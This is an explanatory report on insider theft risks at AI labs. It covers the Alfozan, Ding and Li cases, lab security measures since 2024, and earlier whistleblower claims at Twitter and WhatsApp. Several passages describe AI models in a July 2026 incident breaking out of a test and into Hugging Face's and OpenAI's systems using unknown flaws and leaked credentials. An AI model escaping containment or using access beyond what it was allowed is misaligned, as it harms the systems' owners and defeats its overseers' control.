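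*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives more details from the complaint. Before 28 September, Alfozan allegedly used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and about where its leaders worked. From 24 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build a continuous recorder, listen live and encrypt a memory card. The account was also used to ask about the specific device by its MAC address, a number that identifies network hardware. On 5 October, Alfozan went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. That day, OpenAI's security staff found his unattended bag elsewhere in the office, with his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder inside.

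Some news reports make the video sound more damning than it is. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) says the footage shows Alfozan planting the device on 5 October, and Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) repeats the mistake. OpenAI had found the device five days earlier. The footage shows a man who seems to be checking on it. That still counts against him, but a jury could more easily find an innocent explanation for it than for footage of him plugging the device in.

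OpenAI said it used its own models to find out what the device was and where it came from, and then went to the FBI. It also fired him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the discovery.

### What he allegedly recorded

The quick discovery looks less impressive given what prosecutors said in November. They had found several hundred audio files on a computer belonging to Alfozan, and dozens of these captured OpenAI meetings and conversations from "throughout September 2026", according to the CNBC report in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). A device installed on 28 September cannot have made recordings throughout the month. If the prosecutors are right, he had already been recording for weeks by other means, such as another recorder or a phone, and OpenAI found only the last attempt.

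Prosecutors say many of the recordings cover what "may be" trade secrets. Focal News reports that at least one captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government, and that prosecutors say he recorded many meetings he had not attended. It also reports that he had AI-generated transcripts, sorted by date and content. Such transcripts would make it easy to find the few minutes in a month of meetings when somebody explained a new training method.

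Prosecutors say he also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. In October, OpenAI had said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Both statements can be true, because a confidential file can be a plan or a slide deck, and OpenAI's list did not include the conversations and ordinary documents that prosecutors now describe. OpenAI's statement is the best public evidence that he did not get any weights, but the company made it early in the investigation.

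### The Saudi link and the state of the case

In May 2026, a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit Alfozan wrote to him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", according to a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors also say Alfozan was in touch with the Saudi communications ministry.

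These messages show that a foreign official wanted to hire him, but nothing made public shows anyone asking him to record a meeting. An engineer might collect secrets on his own initiative to impress a future employer, and prosecutors would find much the same messages whether or not someone had told him to do it.

The dispute over his travel is just as unsettled. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, but his lawyers said that 96 of the 138 flights he had booked since January 2021 were one-way. His wife and baby left the country after his arrest. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege a Saudi military official bought their business-class tickets. The defence says the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

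The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse changed his mind about bail for the engineer, Alfozan. In October the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover the whole bond. Tse asked whether it would still do so at $10 million, called the offer a blank cheque and kept Alfozan in custody. On 24 November Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, adding that the government did not have one.

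Tse was deciding whether Alfozan might flee, and his remark was about spying for Saudi Arabia, so it does not clear Alfozan of making the recordings. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, and it set a hearing for 3 December.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Chhabria also worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage or stealing trade secrets, although FBI director Kash Patel spoke of protecting American innovation when he announced the arrest. The offence covers trying to use a device to intercept a conversation, so a jury could convict him without deciding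 whether he obtained anything valuable or whom it was for.

### Ding and Google's data centres

In March 2024, the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on four counts of stealing trade secrets. According to LAist's *Chinese national arrested and charged with stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he allegedly took more than 500 files while secretly working with two companies in China. Prosecutors later added counts of economic espionage, or stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government.

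The files described the chips and machines in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one training run. They contained no model weights, and they were not quite algorithmic secrets because they covered the equipment used to train a model, not the training method. Ding had founded a company in Shanghai that was trying to build its own large training cluster, and the files would have been extremely useful to it.

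From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied material from company files into another format on his work laptop, then uploaded it to a personal cloud account. Google became suspicious only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google then learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It checked its records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, about nineteen months after the first. According to the indictment, a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was in the United States.

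Google had a record of Ding's theft for more than a year before anyone looked at it. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any lab, yet Ding was caught largely because he was careless.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyer had argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected that conclusion, but the claim of broad access resembles the former employees' complaints about OpenAI. However, a defence lawyer has an incentive to emphasise broad access, and access to data-centre documents is weak evidence about access to model weights.

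### Li and xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he copied confidential material from his work laptop to a personal account that July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. He then allegedly renamed files and deleted logs to hide what he had done. xAI says it noticed within three weeks, and that Li admitted taking files at a meeting where his lawyer was present.

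In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Judges grant such orders quickly, to prevent harm while a case continues, so the order was not a finding that he stole anything. His alleged admission is stronger evidence, but the public knows of it mainly through the company suing him.

xAI's allegations concern source code and technical material, which may well include algorithmic secrets, but not weights. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to get at such secrets, and alleged that a second engineer had sent code to his own devices. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because it said too little about what OpenAI itself had done. xAI has a commercial interest in making its rival look like a thief, so its account of both engineers deserves some caution.

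| Case | Weights | Algorithmic secrets | Conversations | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | OpenAI reported no sign of it | Possibly, in the recordings | Yes, prosecutors allege | Charged with secret recording; pleaded not guilty |
| Ding, Google | No | Related material on chips and data centres | No | Convicted in January 2026 |
| Li, xAI | Not alleged | Probably, if xAI's allegations are true | Not alleged | Civil suit; temporary order against him in 2025 |

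### No known insider theft of weights

No frontier lab insider is publicly known to have stolen the lab's unreleased weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no documented theft of weights by anyone up to December 2025, and neither the Alfozan case nor contractors' misuse of Anthropic's models in 2026 changes that. The closest case is the leak of a Mistral model by someone who had legitimate access to the weights, but through one of Mistral's customers.

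The lack of known cases is less reassuring if such thefts rarely come to light. Suppose a lab notices half of all thefts and goes public, or to court, over half of those. Each theft then has a one in four chance of becoming known. If there had been two thefts, the chance that the public had heard of neither would be $0.75^2$, or 56%. With ten, it would be about 6%. The rates are invented, but they show that the lack of known cases is decent evidence against widespread theft and very poor evidence against one or two thefts.

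Labs can also choose not to disclose a breach. Google and OpenAI each had a suspect who might leave the country, and xAI wanted its files back, so all three had a reason to involve the authorities or a court. A lab that found an unexplained copy of its weights and had no suspect would have much less to gain from announcing it. OpenAI kept quiet about its 2023 break-in for over a year.

### What the cases do for the warnings

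The cases support Saunders and Aschenbrenner on one important point, that the kind of insider they worried about exists. One engineer has been found guilty of stealing AI technology for China's benefit, and two others are accused of taking secrets from their labs.

Labs sometimes catch insiders, but mostly after the material has been taken. Ding had finished most of his copying before Google noticed. xAI, by its own account, took up to three weeks to notice Li's copying. Alfozan allegedly had a month of recordings on his own computer. A late discovery can still lead to a prosecution or a court order to return files. It would not be enough for the theft of model weights that Saunders described, because a lab that discovers the copy two weeks later has already lost the model.

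None of the three cases confirms that hundreds of engineers could reach model weights. The cases might seem to count against Saunders, because an OpenAI engineer who could copy the company's best model would have had little reason to hide a microphone in toilet paper.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for 2026, when OpenAI had had more than two years to fix whatever Saunders saw. It is barely persuasive for 2022 and 2023, and even for 2026 it assumes that Alfozan wanted a model. The three men were mostly in a position to profit from knowledge. Ding was starting a computing company, Li had a job waiting at a rival, and Alfozan was discussing one in Saudi Arabia. An engineer can use a method in a new job for years without anyone proving where it came from. Stolen weights are harder to use openly, because a rival lab that sold another company's model would risk being found out quickly. Governments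 and criminals who can run weights in private are the most likely to want them, and they have more reason than a job-hunting engineer to hide the theft.

Li's case and Alfozan's give more support to Aschenbrenner's narrower claim, that methods were the more urgent thing to protect. Both involve the kind of information he was worried about, and a microphone can pick up that information whatever controls a lab puts around its weights.

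## Company responses and security changes since 2024

Saunders and Aschenbrenner had both left OpenAI by May 2024, so neither has seen what protects the company's models now. OpenAI argues that a lot has changed. AsiaOne reported that its spokeswoman Elana Widmann told reporters the company's recent actions showed its security programme finding risks and responding decisively. Her claim concerns how fast OpenAI responds, while the former employees had mostly complained about problems that managers already knew of and left alone.

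OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* also explains that weights are hard to secure because they have to be online, both to serve customers and so that researchers can train new models. This makes research machines, and the credentials that give access to them, targets. A computer must also decrypt the weights before using them, so at some point an unprotected copy exists in its memory. This description is fair, and it makes Saunders's account more believable because it puts the weights on the same machines that researchers use every day.

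### The board committee and the 2025 controls

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, eleven days after Leike's posts. Altman was a member at first. On 16 September, the day before Saunders testified, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent of management. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, and it could delay a model's release. The company also said it had divided up internal information more strictly and added staff to its round-the-clock security team.

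A committee like this could help with the complaint that leaders put release dates ahead of security. It cannot find flaws by itself, and its main power, delaying a release, comes too late to prevent a theft. Delaying GPT-4, for example, would only have kept the finished model inside OpenAI for longer. The committee already existed in 2026 when executives told two worried employees that tests had to go ahead on schedule. It is unclear whether its members heard about this.

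In July 2025, the Financial Times reported a broader tightening of security at OpenAI. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which summarises the article, OpenAI had added stricter controls on sensitive information and vetted staff more thoroughly. It had been working on this since 2024 but sped up after DeepSeek released its rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anyone with a customer account can attempt that, so vetting employees does little to stop it. The episode seems to have made OpenAI more careful about threats in general.

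The newspaper reported that OpenAI put sensitive projects in "tents", so staff could discuss them only with colleagues cleared for the same project. It also reported that the company kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

Tents protect algorithmic secrets, but they protect model weights less well unless file permissions follow the same boundaries. Isolated computers protect anything that can stay on them extremely well, but a model that serves customers cannot stay there. The block on internet connections comes closest to addressing Saunders's criticism, because an engineer who got past the access controls would still need an approved route to the outside.

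That block evidently did not cover everything, since some research work at OpenAI could still reach the internet a year after the Financial Times article. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Afterwards OpenAI suspended research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Those runs may have had approved exceptions to the block, but a thief would look for such exceptions.

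### What OpenAI changed after the July break-out

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the models in the incident got into OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. They combined previously unknown flaws with stolen account credentials that had been leaked online. Former employees had been saying for two years that OpenAI's internal systems had exploitable holes, and Brockman's account confirmed that they still did in the summer of 2026. He did not say that the models could have reached any weights.

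OpenAI announced new controls on 7 August, the morning after it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists restricted network access, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption for model weights. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. When it released the model in September, it wrote in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had added encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during and after training.

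Encryption makes a checkpoint unreadable without the key. It would stop an engineer who found a forgotten copy in a badly protected folder or a hacker who stole a disk, but not an employee whose account can request the key or someone who controls a machine while the model is running on it. How much it helps depends on how many accounts can decrypt the checkpoint, and OpenAI does not appear to have published that number.

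OpenAI also reduced "standing privileges", permissions that an account holds all the time instead of requesting them when a task requires them. This change is less noticeable but may matter more, because a stolen password then gives access to less. OpenAI made the change to contain its models and the code they write, but it limits human thieves too. The company also removed shared services that might have been vulnerable and said it was improving its collection of security logs, though Ding's case at Google showed that logs are of limited use if nobody reads them.

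OpenAI's strictest rules applied only to Astra and to models built for cyber work. Its second-best models would still be worth stealing, as GPT-4 was in 2022.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It estimated that monitoring its models used computing power equal to about 20% of the work being monitored. This is evidence against DePue's claim about speed and security, but it is weaker than it looks because OpenAI paused to contain its models after they had attacked another company, not to prevent theft. It also told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports. No lab has publicly announced a comparable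 pause over the risk of theft alone.

### The sprint and the quarter of the engineers

Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive in charge of product development, ordered the August 2026 reassignment of a quarter of the production engineers, according to AsiaOne's source. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI described something similar, saying 25% of its product engineers took part in a security "sprint", a short burst of concentrated work.

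These are probably the same event. If so, the reassignment was a smaller change than it sounded, because people go back to their old jobs after a sprint. If they are separate, OpenAI has done considerably more than it has publicized, which would be unusual for a company under this much criticism.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* has the most detail on the sprint. OpenAI called an internal "code red" and put more than 250 people to work across more than 100 service areas. AI agents searched for flaws, tried to reproduce them on running copies of the software and wrote all the fixes, while people reviewed the important changes. About 37% of the findings were duplicates. Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

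The figure of 53 shows that OpenAI can move very fast when it wants to. But OpenAI also wrote that it began by gathering existing findings into one list, and that teams started on urgent issues before they had finished mapping their systems. So at least some of the 53 were probably already known, which fits the long delays that Gladstone's anonymous researcher described. OpenAI also found that some fixes its engineers had accepted into the code had not reached all the machines that needed them, so it began checking the machines too.

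A sprint like this would be a good way to find the kind of vulnerability that Saunders described, but a poor way to find permissions that someone deliberately made too broad. If someone decided that every engineer should be able to read a project, the software is working as designed and a search for bugs will not flag that access.

On 2 November, OpenAI announced another sprint, this time with researchers from the security firm Cathedral, who would use OpenAI's models to attack its defences. Reuters published its investigation the next day, so the company may have known about it in advance. The company has also raised its top reward for outsiders who report an exceptional critical flaw to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). That gives people like the Hacktron researchers a better reason to report what they find, though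 outsiders rarely see the internal systems that former employees were worried about.

### Former spies and locked doors

The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces" (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board.

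People with this background know how foreign services recruit, pressure and plant employees, which most engineers do not. They are likely to help against spies and bribed staff, but will help much less when an honest employee's laptop is infected. Mahairas arrived a month after OpenAI hired Alfozan, so the case is weak evidence about whether the new vetting works.

| OpenAI's measure | Who has described it | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves open |
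|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee, 2024 | OpenAI | Leaders who put release dates first | Particular flaws; theft before release |
| Tents, isolated computers and blocked connections, 2025 | Financial Times, from unnamed people | Loose talk; copying files out | Research machines that need a connection |
| Encrypted checkpoints and fewer standing privileges, 2026 | OpenAI | Stray copies; stolen accounts | Staff who can lawfully decrypt the weights |
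| Security sprint, 2026 | OpenAI; Reuters' source reported the reassignment | Software flaws, including old ones | Permissions that are too broad by design |
| Hires from US intelligence, 2025 and 2026 | Financial Times; some hires are public | Spies and bribed staff | Infected laptops |

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have publicly verified any row of this table. Hacktron's break-in is the closest thing to an independent test, and OpenAI did badly in it.

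### Anthropic's narrower promise about insiders

Anthropic has been more specific than OpenAI about which insiders it is trying to stop, and it shortened that list in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For models that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, the policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes a security standard for the model weights.

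On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to that standard. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the amended version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision.

The importance of the change depends on what "sophisticated" means. The policy's changelog links the word to people with access to the systems that process model weights, which could include ordinary researchers with no training in espionage or hacking. These people are also the best placed to steal a model, and are roughly the group Saunders was talking about at OpenAI. Under the new wording, Anthropic could meet its own standard even if one of them could steal the weights.

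Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had put under ASL-3. The timing raises the suspicion that the company changed the old wording because it could not meet it in time. Anthropic might answer that the old wording had never been realistic, since somebody has to handle the weights and stopping a determined person who has legitimate access is among the hardest problems in security, and both explanations could be true. Anthropic did publish the change, as a company should when it discovers that its rule is unachievable, but announcing it as a weakness rather than a minor revision would have been more reassuring.

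Despite the exclusion, Anthropic used the footnote to promise controls against most insider risk. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes requiring two people to authorise access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

Two-person approval helps a lot if it works. Take the earlier invented case of 300 people, each with a 0.1% chance a year of falling to an attacker. The chance that at least one falls is about 26%, but the chance that at least two do is

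$$1-(1-p)^{300}-300\,p\,(1-p)^{299}\approx 3.7\%, \qquad p=0.001$$

The real benefit would be smaller, because a busy colleague may approve a request without looking at it and because people's risks are not independent. There would be no benefit if people could bypass the approval step. Saunders's complaint was about vulnerabilities that let people bypass the controls, so a written rule alone would not have addressed it.

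Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Its announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cited RAND's judgment that protection against the strongest states is "currently not possible" without help from the national security community. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the new version includes a public list of goals, among them research projects on unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic said that missing a goal would reflect poorly on it, but that the goals are not hard commitments. This position is honest but softer than the old policy, which let readers ask whether Anthropic had broken a rule.

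In November 2026 Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. It has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own employees. Constantin also quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which it warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and would continue to. Investors can sue a company that conceals risks in such a filing, so this is better evidence about the threat than a press statement, but it doesn't show how many fake applicants were hired.

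### Google DeepMind's ladder

Google DeepMind has published a plan for restricting insider access, but much less about its progress. The 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which Aschenbrenner criticised, sets out security levels that mostly concern who can access model weights. At level 1, the company would limit access to the raw weights of its most valuable models. At level 2, people outside the core research team would need an exception for business need to access them alone. At level 3, staff could access them only from hardened workstations that log their activity.

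Google DeepMind's original security levels are the clearest public description of how a lab would narrow access in stages, and they show why the number of people with access matters less than whether one of them can act alone. Even at level 2, members of the core research team could open the weights by themselves. In 2025, the company replaced its own levels with references to RAND's levels, matched to what a model can do. It called these recommendations for the whole field and argued that one lab's security is worth much less if the others do not follow, an argument that resembles Aschenbrenner's tragedy of the commons.

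Meta has gone further in restricting physical access. According to Constantin, its Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. This protects conversations and whiteboards, but it doesn't stop someone from using stolen passwords remotely.

### What outside assessors may examine

Outsiders have gained more access to the labs than they had when Saunders testified. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from METR would have access like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential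 material and ask for delays.

METR measures what models can do, Apollo studies whether they deceive people, and Transluce and Goodfire build tools for understanding how they work. All four would be good at noticing a model that tries to escape, but none is mainly a security auditor, so they shouldn't be expected to check how many accounts can open a weights file.

A METR employee with a staff account at Anthropic might learn of a security weakness by accident, because they can see whatever that account opens. Saunders was in much the same position at OpenAI. But a company could reasonably redact a report on an unfixed weakness, so the public might hear nothing even if the arrangement worked as intended.

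Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, also provides for external review of the company's regular risk reports. The first report has a section on notable security controls, so a reviewer could see what the company claims, but checking those claims would require access to logs and permission lists as well as the report.

The White House accord may do more. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors are supposed to check, are due a month later. Weight security would fit naturally under "internal controls", but the accord's effect on it probably depends on what the standards require. The commitments are also voluntary.

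### Outside judgments

After more than two years of new committees, hires and controls, the December 2026 ratings on RAND's scale still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, the first level that covers insiders. A lab just below that level may still be vulnerable to a dishonest engineer. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's level 3. Its 2025 wording excluded many of the insiders whom RAND's level includes, so a lab could meet ASL-3 and fall short of RAND's level 3.

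Helen Toner gave a similar account in April 2026 in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She estimated that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes and called stealing them "non-trivial but possible". She also described a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to the labs. Hackers took four terabytes, about the size of the weights file she had in mind, so they can evidently get that much data out of a company.

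Toner's testimony does not rely on inside knowledge of OpenAI's present defences. She raised an obstacle that the companies seldom mention, which is that state employment law may discourage them from vetting and monitoring staff closely enough to defend seriously against insiders. She asked Congress to consider removing such barriers, but wanted the changes to be narrowly targeted. Many of the people who build American AI are foreign nationals, and a lab that treated them all as suspects would lose some of its best researchers.

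## How insider security claims at other technology companies held up

Two claims about other companies resemble Saunders's claim about GPT-4. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told the Senate in 2022 that half the company's employees had access to its live systems. Attaullah Baig, who says he ran security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in 2025 and alleged that about 1,500 engineers could access users' data without leaving a trace. Unlike Saunders, both men worked in security, and both claims are old enough for other evidence to have emerged.

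### Zatko and Twitter's live systems

Zatko, a veteran hacker better known as Mudge, joined Twitter in November 2020, four months after teenagers got into employees' accounts and used them to post a Bitcoin scam under the names of Joe Biden, Barack Obama and others. Twitter fired him in January 2022, and his complaint to federal agencies became public that August.

His main concern was the "production environment", the systems that run the live service and hold its users' data. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, he worried that an employee who sympathised with the rioters might tamper with the platform. CNN (2022) reported from his disclosure that he tried to restrict engineers' access to production but learned that Twitter had no practical way to do it.

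At the hearing on 13 September 2022, Zatko said that "half the company has access to the production environment", according to Hendrix's transcript. KTVZ's *Twitter is unable to catch and remove foreign agents in its ranks* explains that he meant all the engineers, about half of roughly 7,000 employees. So Zatko was talking about some 3,500 people and said which ones, while Saunders never said who his "hundreds" were.

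In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to further questions from senators, Zatko said that Twitter gave every engineer production access when they joined (Zatko, 2022). This claim is much easier to check than Saunders's account of people getting around access controls, because any engineer who worked at Twitter in those years would know whether they had been given access.

Zatko was careful to separate what he had seen from what others had told him. He wrote that "numerous engineers" had told him anyone with basic access could work out how to post as any user. He was confident that Twitter usually couldn't tell whether an employee had looked at user data, because he had repeatedly asked who had opened something and been told there was no way to know. He said he had heard of Twitter's alleged use of unlicensed data only days before his dismissal and had been unable to investigate.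 He also didn't extend his accusations to other companies when a senator asked which ones had such problems, answering that he knew of none as bad.

Zatko's weakest claim was that Twitter had misled the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that had supervised its security since 2011. Carpenter (2022), in *Why Twitter executives shouldn’t sweat a whistleblower’s Senate testimony too much*, pointed to Senator Marsha Blackburn's question about whether Zatko had been on calls where he heard the misrepresentations himself. In his written answers, Zatko relayed what colleagues had told him, saying he "was made aware" that Twitter would describe one narrow fix and let the FTC think it applied everywhere.

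### What later events confirmed

Twitter called Zatko's allegations "riddled with inaccuracies" and said it had tightened security since 2020 and had rules about who could access its systems. Columbia Journalism Review also cites a Washington Post report in which a person familiar with Zatko's time at Twitter said the company had investigated his security claims and found them sensationalistic and without merit. According to KION, Twitter said automated checks kept laptops with outdated software from accessing production systems, and that employees could change the live product only after their code had met review requirements.

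None of this contradicts the figure of half the company. Reviewing new code before it goes live doesn't limit how many people can look at data, and a laptop with current software passes the check no matter who is using it.

Other evidence supports Zatko's claims about access. In the case that led to the 2011 order, the FTC alleged that Twitter had once given almost all its employees administrative control of the system. The 2020 hack showed what an outsider could do with a few employees' accounts. In January 2023 the Washington Post reported that another former employee had told the FTC that engineers could still post from any account with an internal tool once called "GodMode". This account is the closest thing to direct confirmation, but it is not completely independent, because the same nonprofit, Whistleblower Aid, represented both Zatko and this employee.

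A month before the hearing, a jury had also convicted a former Twitter manager in a case about passing dissidents' personal information to Saudi Arabia. The spying took place years before Zatko arrived, so the case supports his fear of foreign agents better than his description of the company in 2021.

The official proceedings are less conclusive than the headlines suggest. The $150 million penalty Twitter paid in May 2022 came before Zatko's complaint and concerned the use of phone numbers and e-mail addresses for advertising. His disclosure did trigger a new FTC investigation, according to ABC17 News' *Elon Musk and X can't escape government oversight, judge rules*. Platformer's *The FTC takes aim at X* reports that the Justice Department described continuing concerns about employees' access to data in a September 2023 filing. By then Elon Musk had owned the company for almost a year, so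 the "chaotic environment" that Fortune (2023) quotes from the same filing refers to the company under Musk rather than the one Zatko had known.

In 2022 Musk had an interest in Zatko's allegations being believed, and he cited them while trying to get out of buying Twitter. He completed the purchase before a trial could test them, and his interest is now the opposite. In May 2026 his company asked the FTC to end its supervision of the company. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) states that the company has never violated the 2022 order and that FTI Consulting, an outside assessor, found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025. The FTC (2026) invited public comment on the petition in June.

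The assessment covers a period that began sixteen months after Zatko left, so it doesn't show what engineers could access in 2021. X chose and paid the assessor, with the FTC's approval, and Zatko had told senators that such payments create perverse incentives.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the claim that half of Twitter's staff had production access. It is very likely true in substance, since Twitter never offered a different number and another insider described much the same problem. The claim that executives deliberately deceived the FTC remains unproven.

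### Baig and WhatsApp

Baig's claim is closer to Saunders's in size. He alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers could access anyone's personal data without leaving a trace, according to Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025). He based this on a red-team exercise, and if Meta kept the results, they could confirm or refute the number.

Articles already report his other numbers differently. He alleged that hackers were taking over roughly 100,000 WhatsApp accounts a day in 2022. For 2024, Schneier on Security's *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security* (2025) reports up to 400,000 users locked out each day, while Frank on Fraud reports up to 500,000 accounts hijacked. These may be two different measures in the complaint, but a reader of only one article would not know that.

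Meta fired Baig in February 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports that the firing came less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his claims distorted. It does not seem to have published its own count of engineers with access.

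On 23 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud against shareholders, but allowed him to try again. He had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC disclosure rules, securities fraud or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Meta has since asked the court to permanently dismiss the fourth version of his complaint, arguing that he still hasn't shown that the managers responsible knew about his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

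Beeler did not decide how many engineers could reach user data. Baig could be right about the 1,500 and still lose, because a privacy failure need not be a fraud on shareholders. He could also win without proving the number, since the legal test is whether an employee reasonably believed what he reported. Outsiders would learn much about WhatsApp's access controls from the case only if it survived long enough for Baig's lawyers to demand the red-team results.

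### A whistleblower who had invented the story

Neither man's main claim has turned out to be false, but a security claim by an insider at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti was. In late 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer there, used his own access to copy company data, then posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded about $2 million to return it. After the FBI searched his home, he contacted journalists as an anonymous whistleblower and told them that Ubiquiti was playing down a catastrophic breach by an outside attacker. The company's shares fell by about 20%. Sharp pleaded guilty in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

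Sharp had worked on the systems he described and knew their technical details, so reporters had good reason to find him credible. Much of what he told them was accurate. Someone had got in with powerful credentials, but Sharp lied about who it was. He had also altered log settings to hide his tracks, so even internal records were not a reliable check on his account.

### What researchers have measured

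The research on whistleblowers is mostly about accounting fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. To remove frivolous cases, it excluded lawsuits that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums. Among frauds exposed by someone outside the company's management, employees revealed about 17%, more than the SEC or the auditors did.

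This is good evidence that employees know things regulators miss, but it does not measure how often they are right. If employees exposed 30 real frauds, the study would look the same whether they had made 35 allegations in all or 300, because it starts from the frauds.

Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing*, took the more useful approach of starting with companies whose employees had alleged financial wrongdoing and comparing them with similar companies. Share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around the allegation, and by 7.3% if it involved manipulated earnings. The accused companies later restated their accounts more often, faced more shareholder lawsuits and had worse results than the comparison companies.

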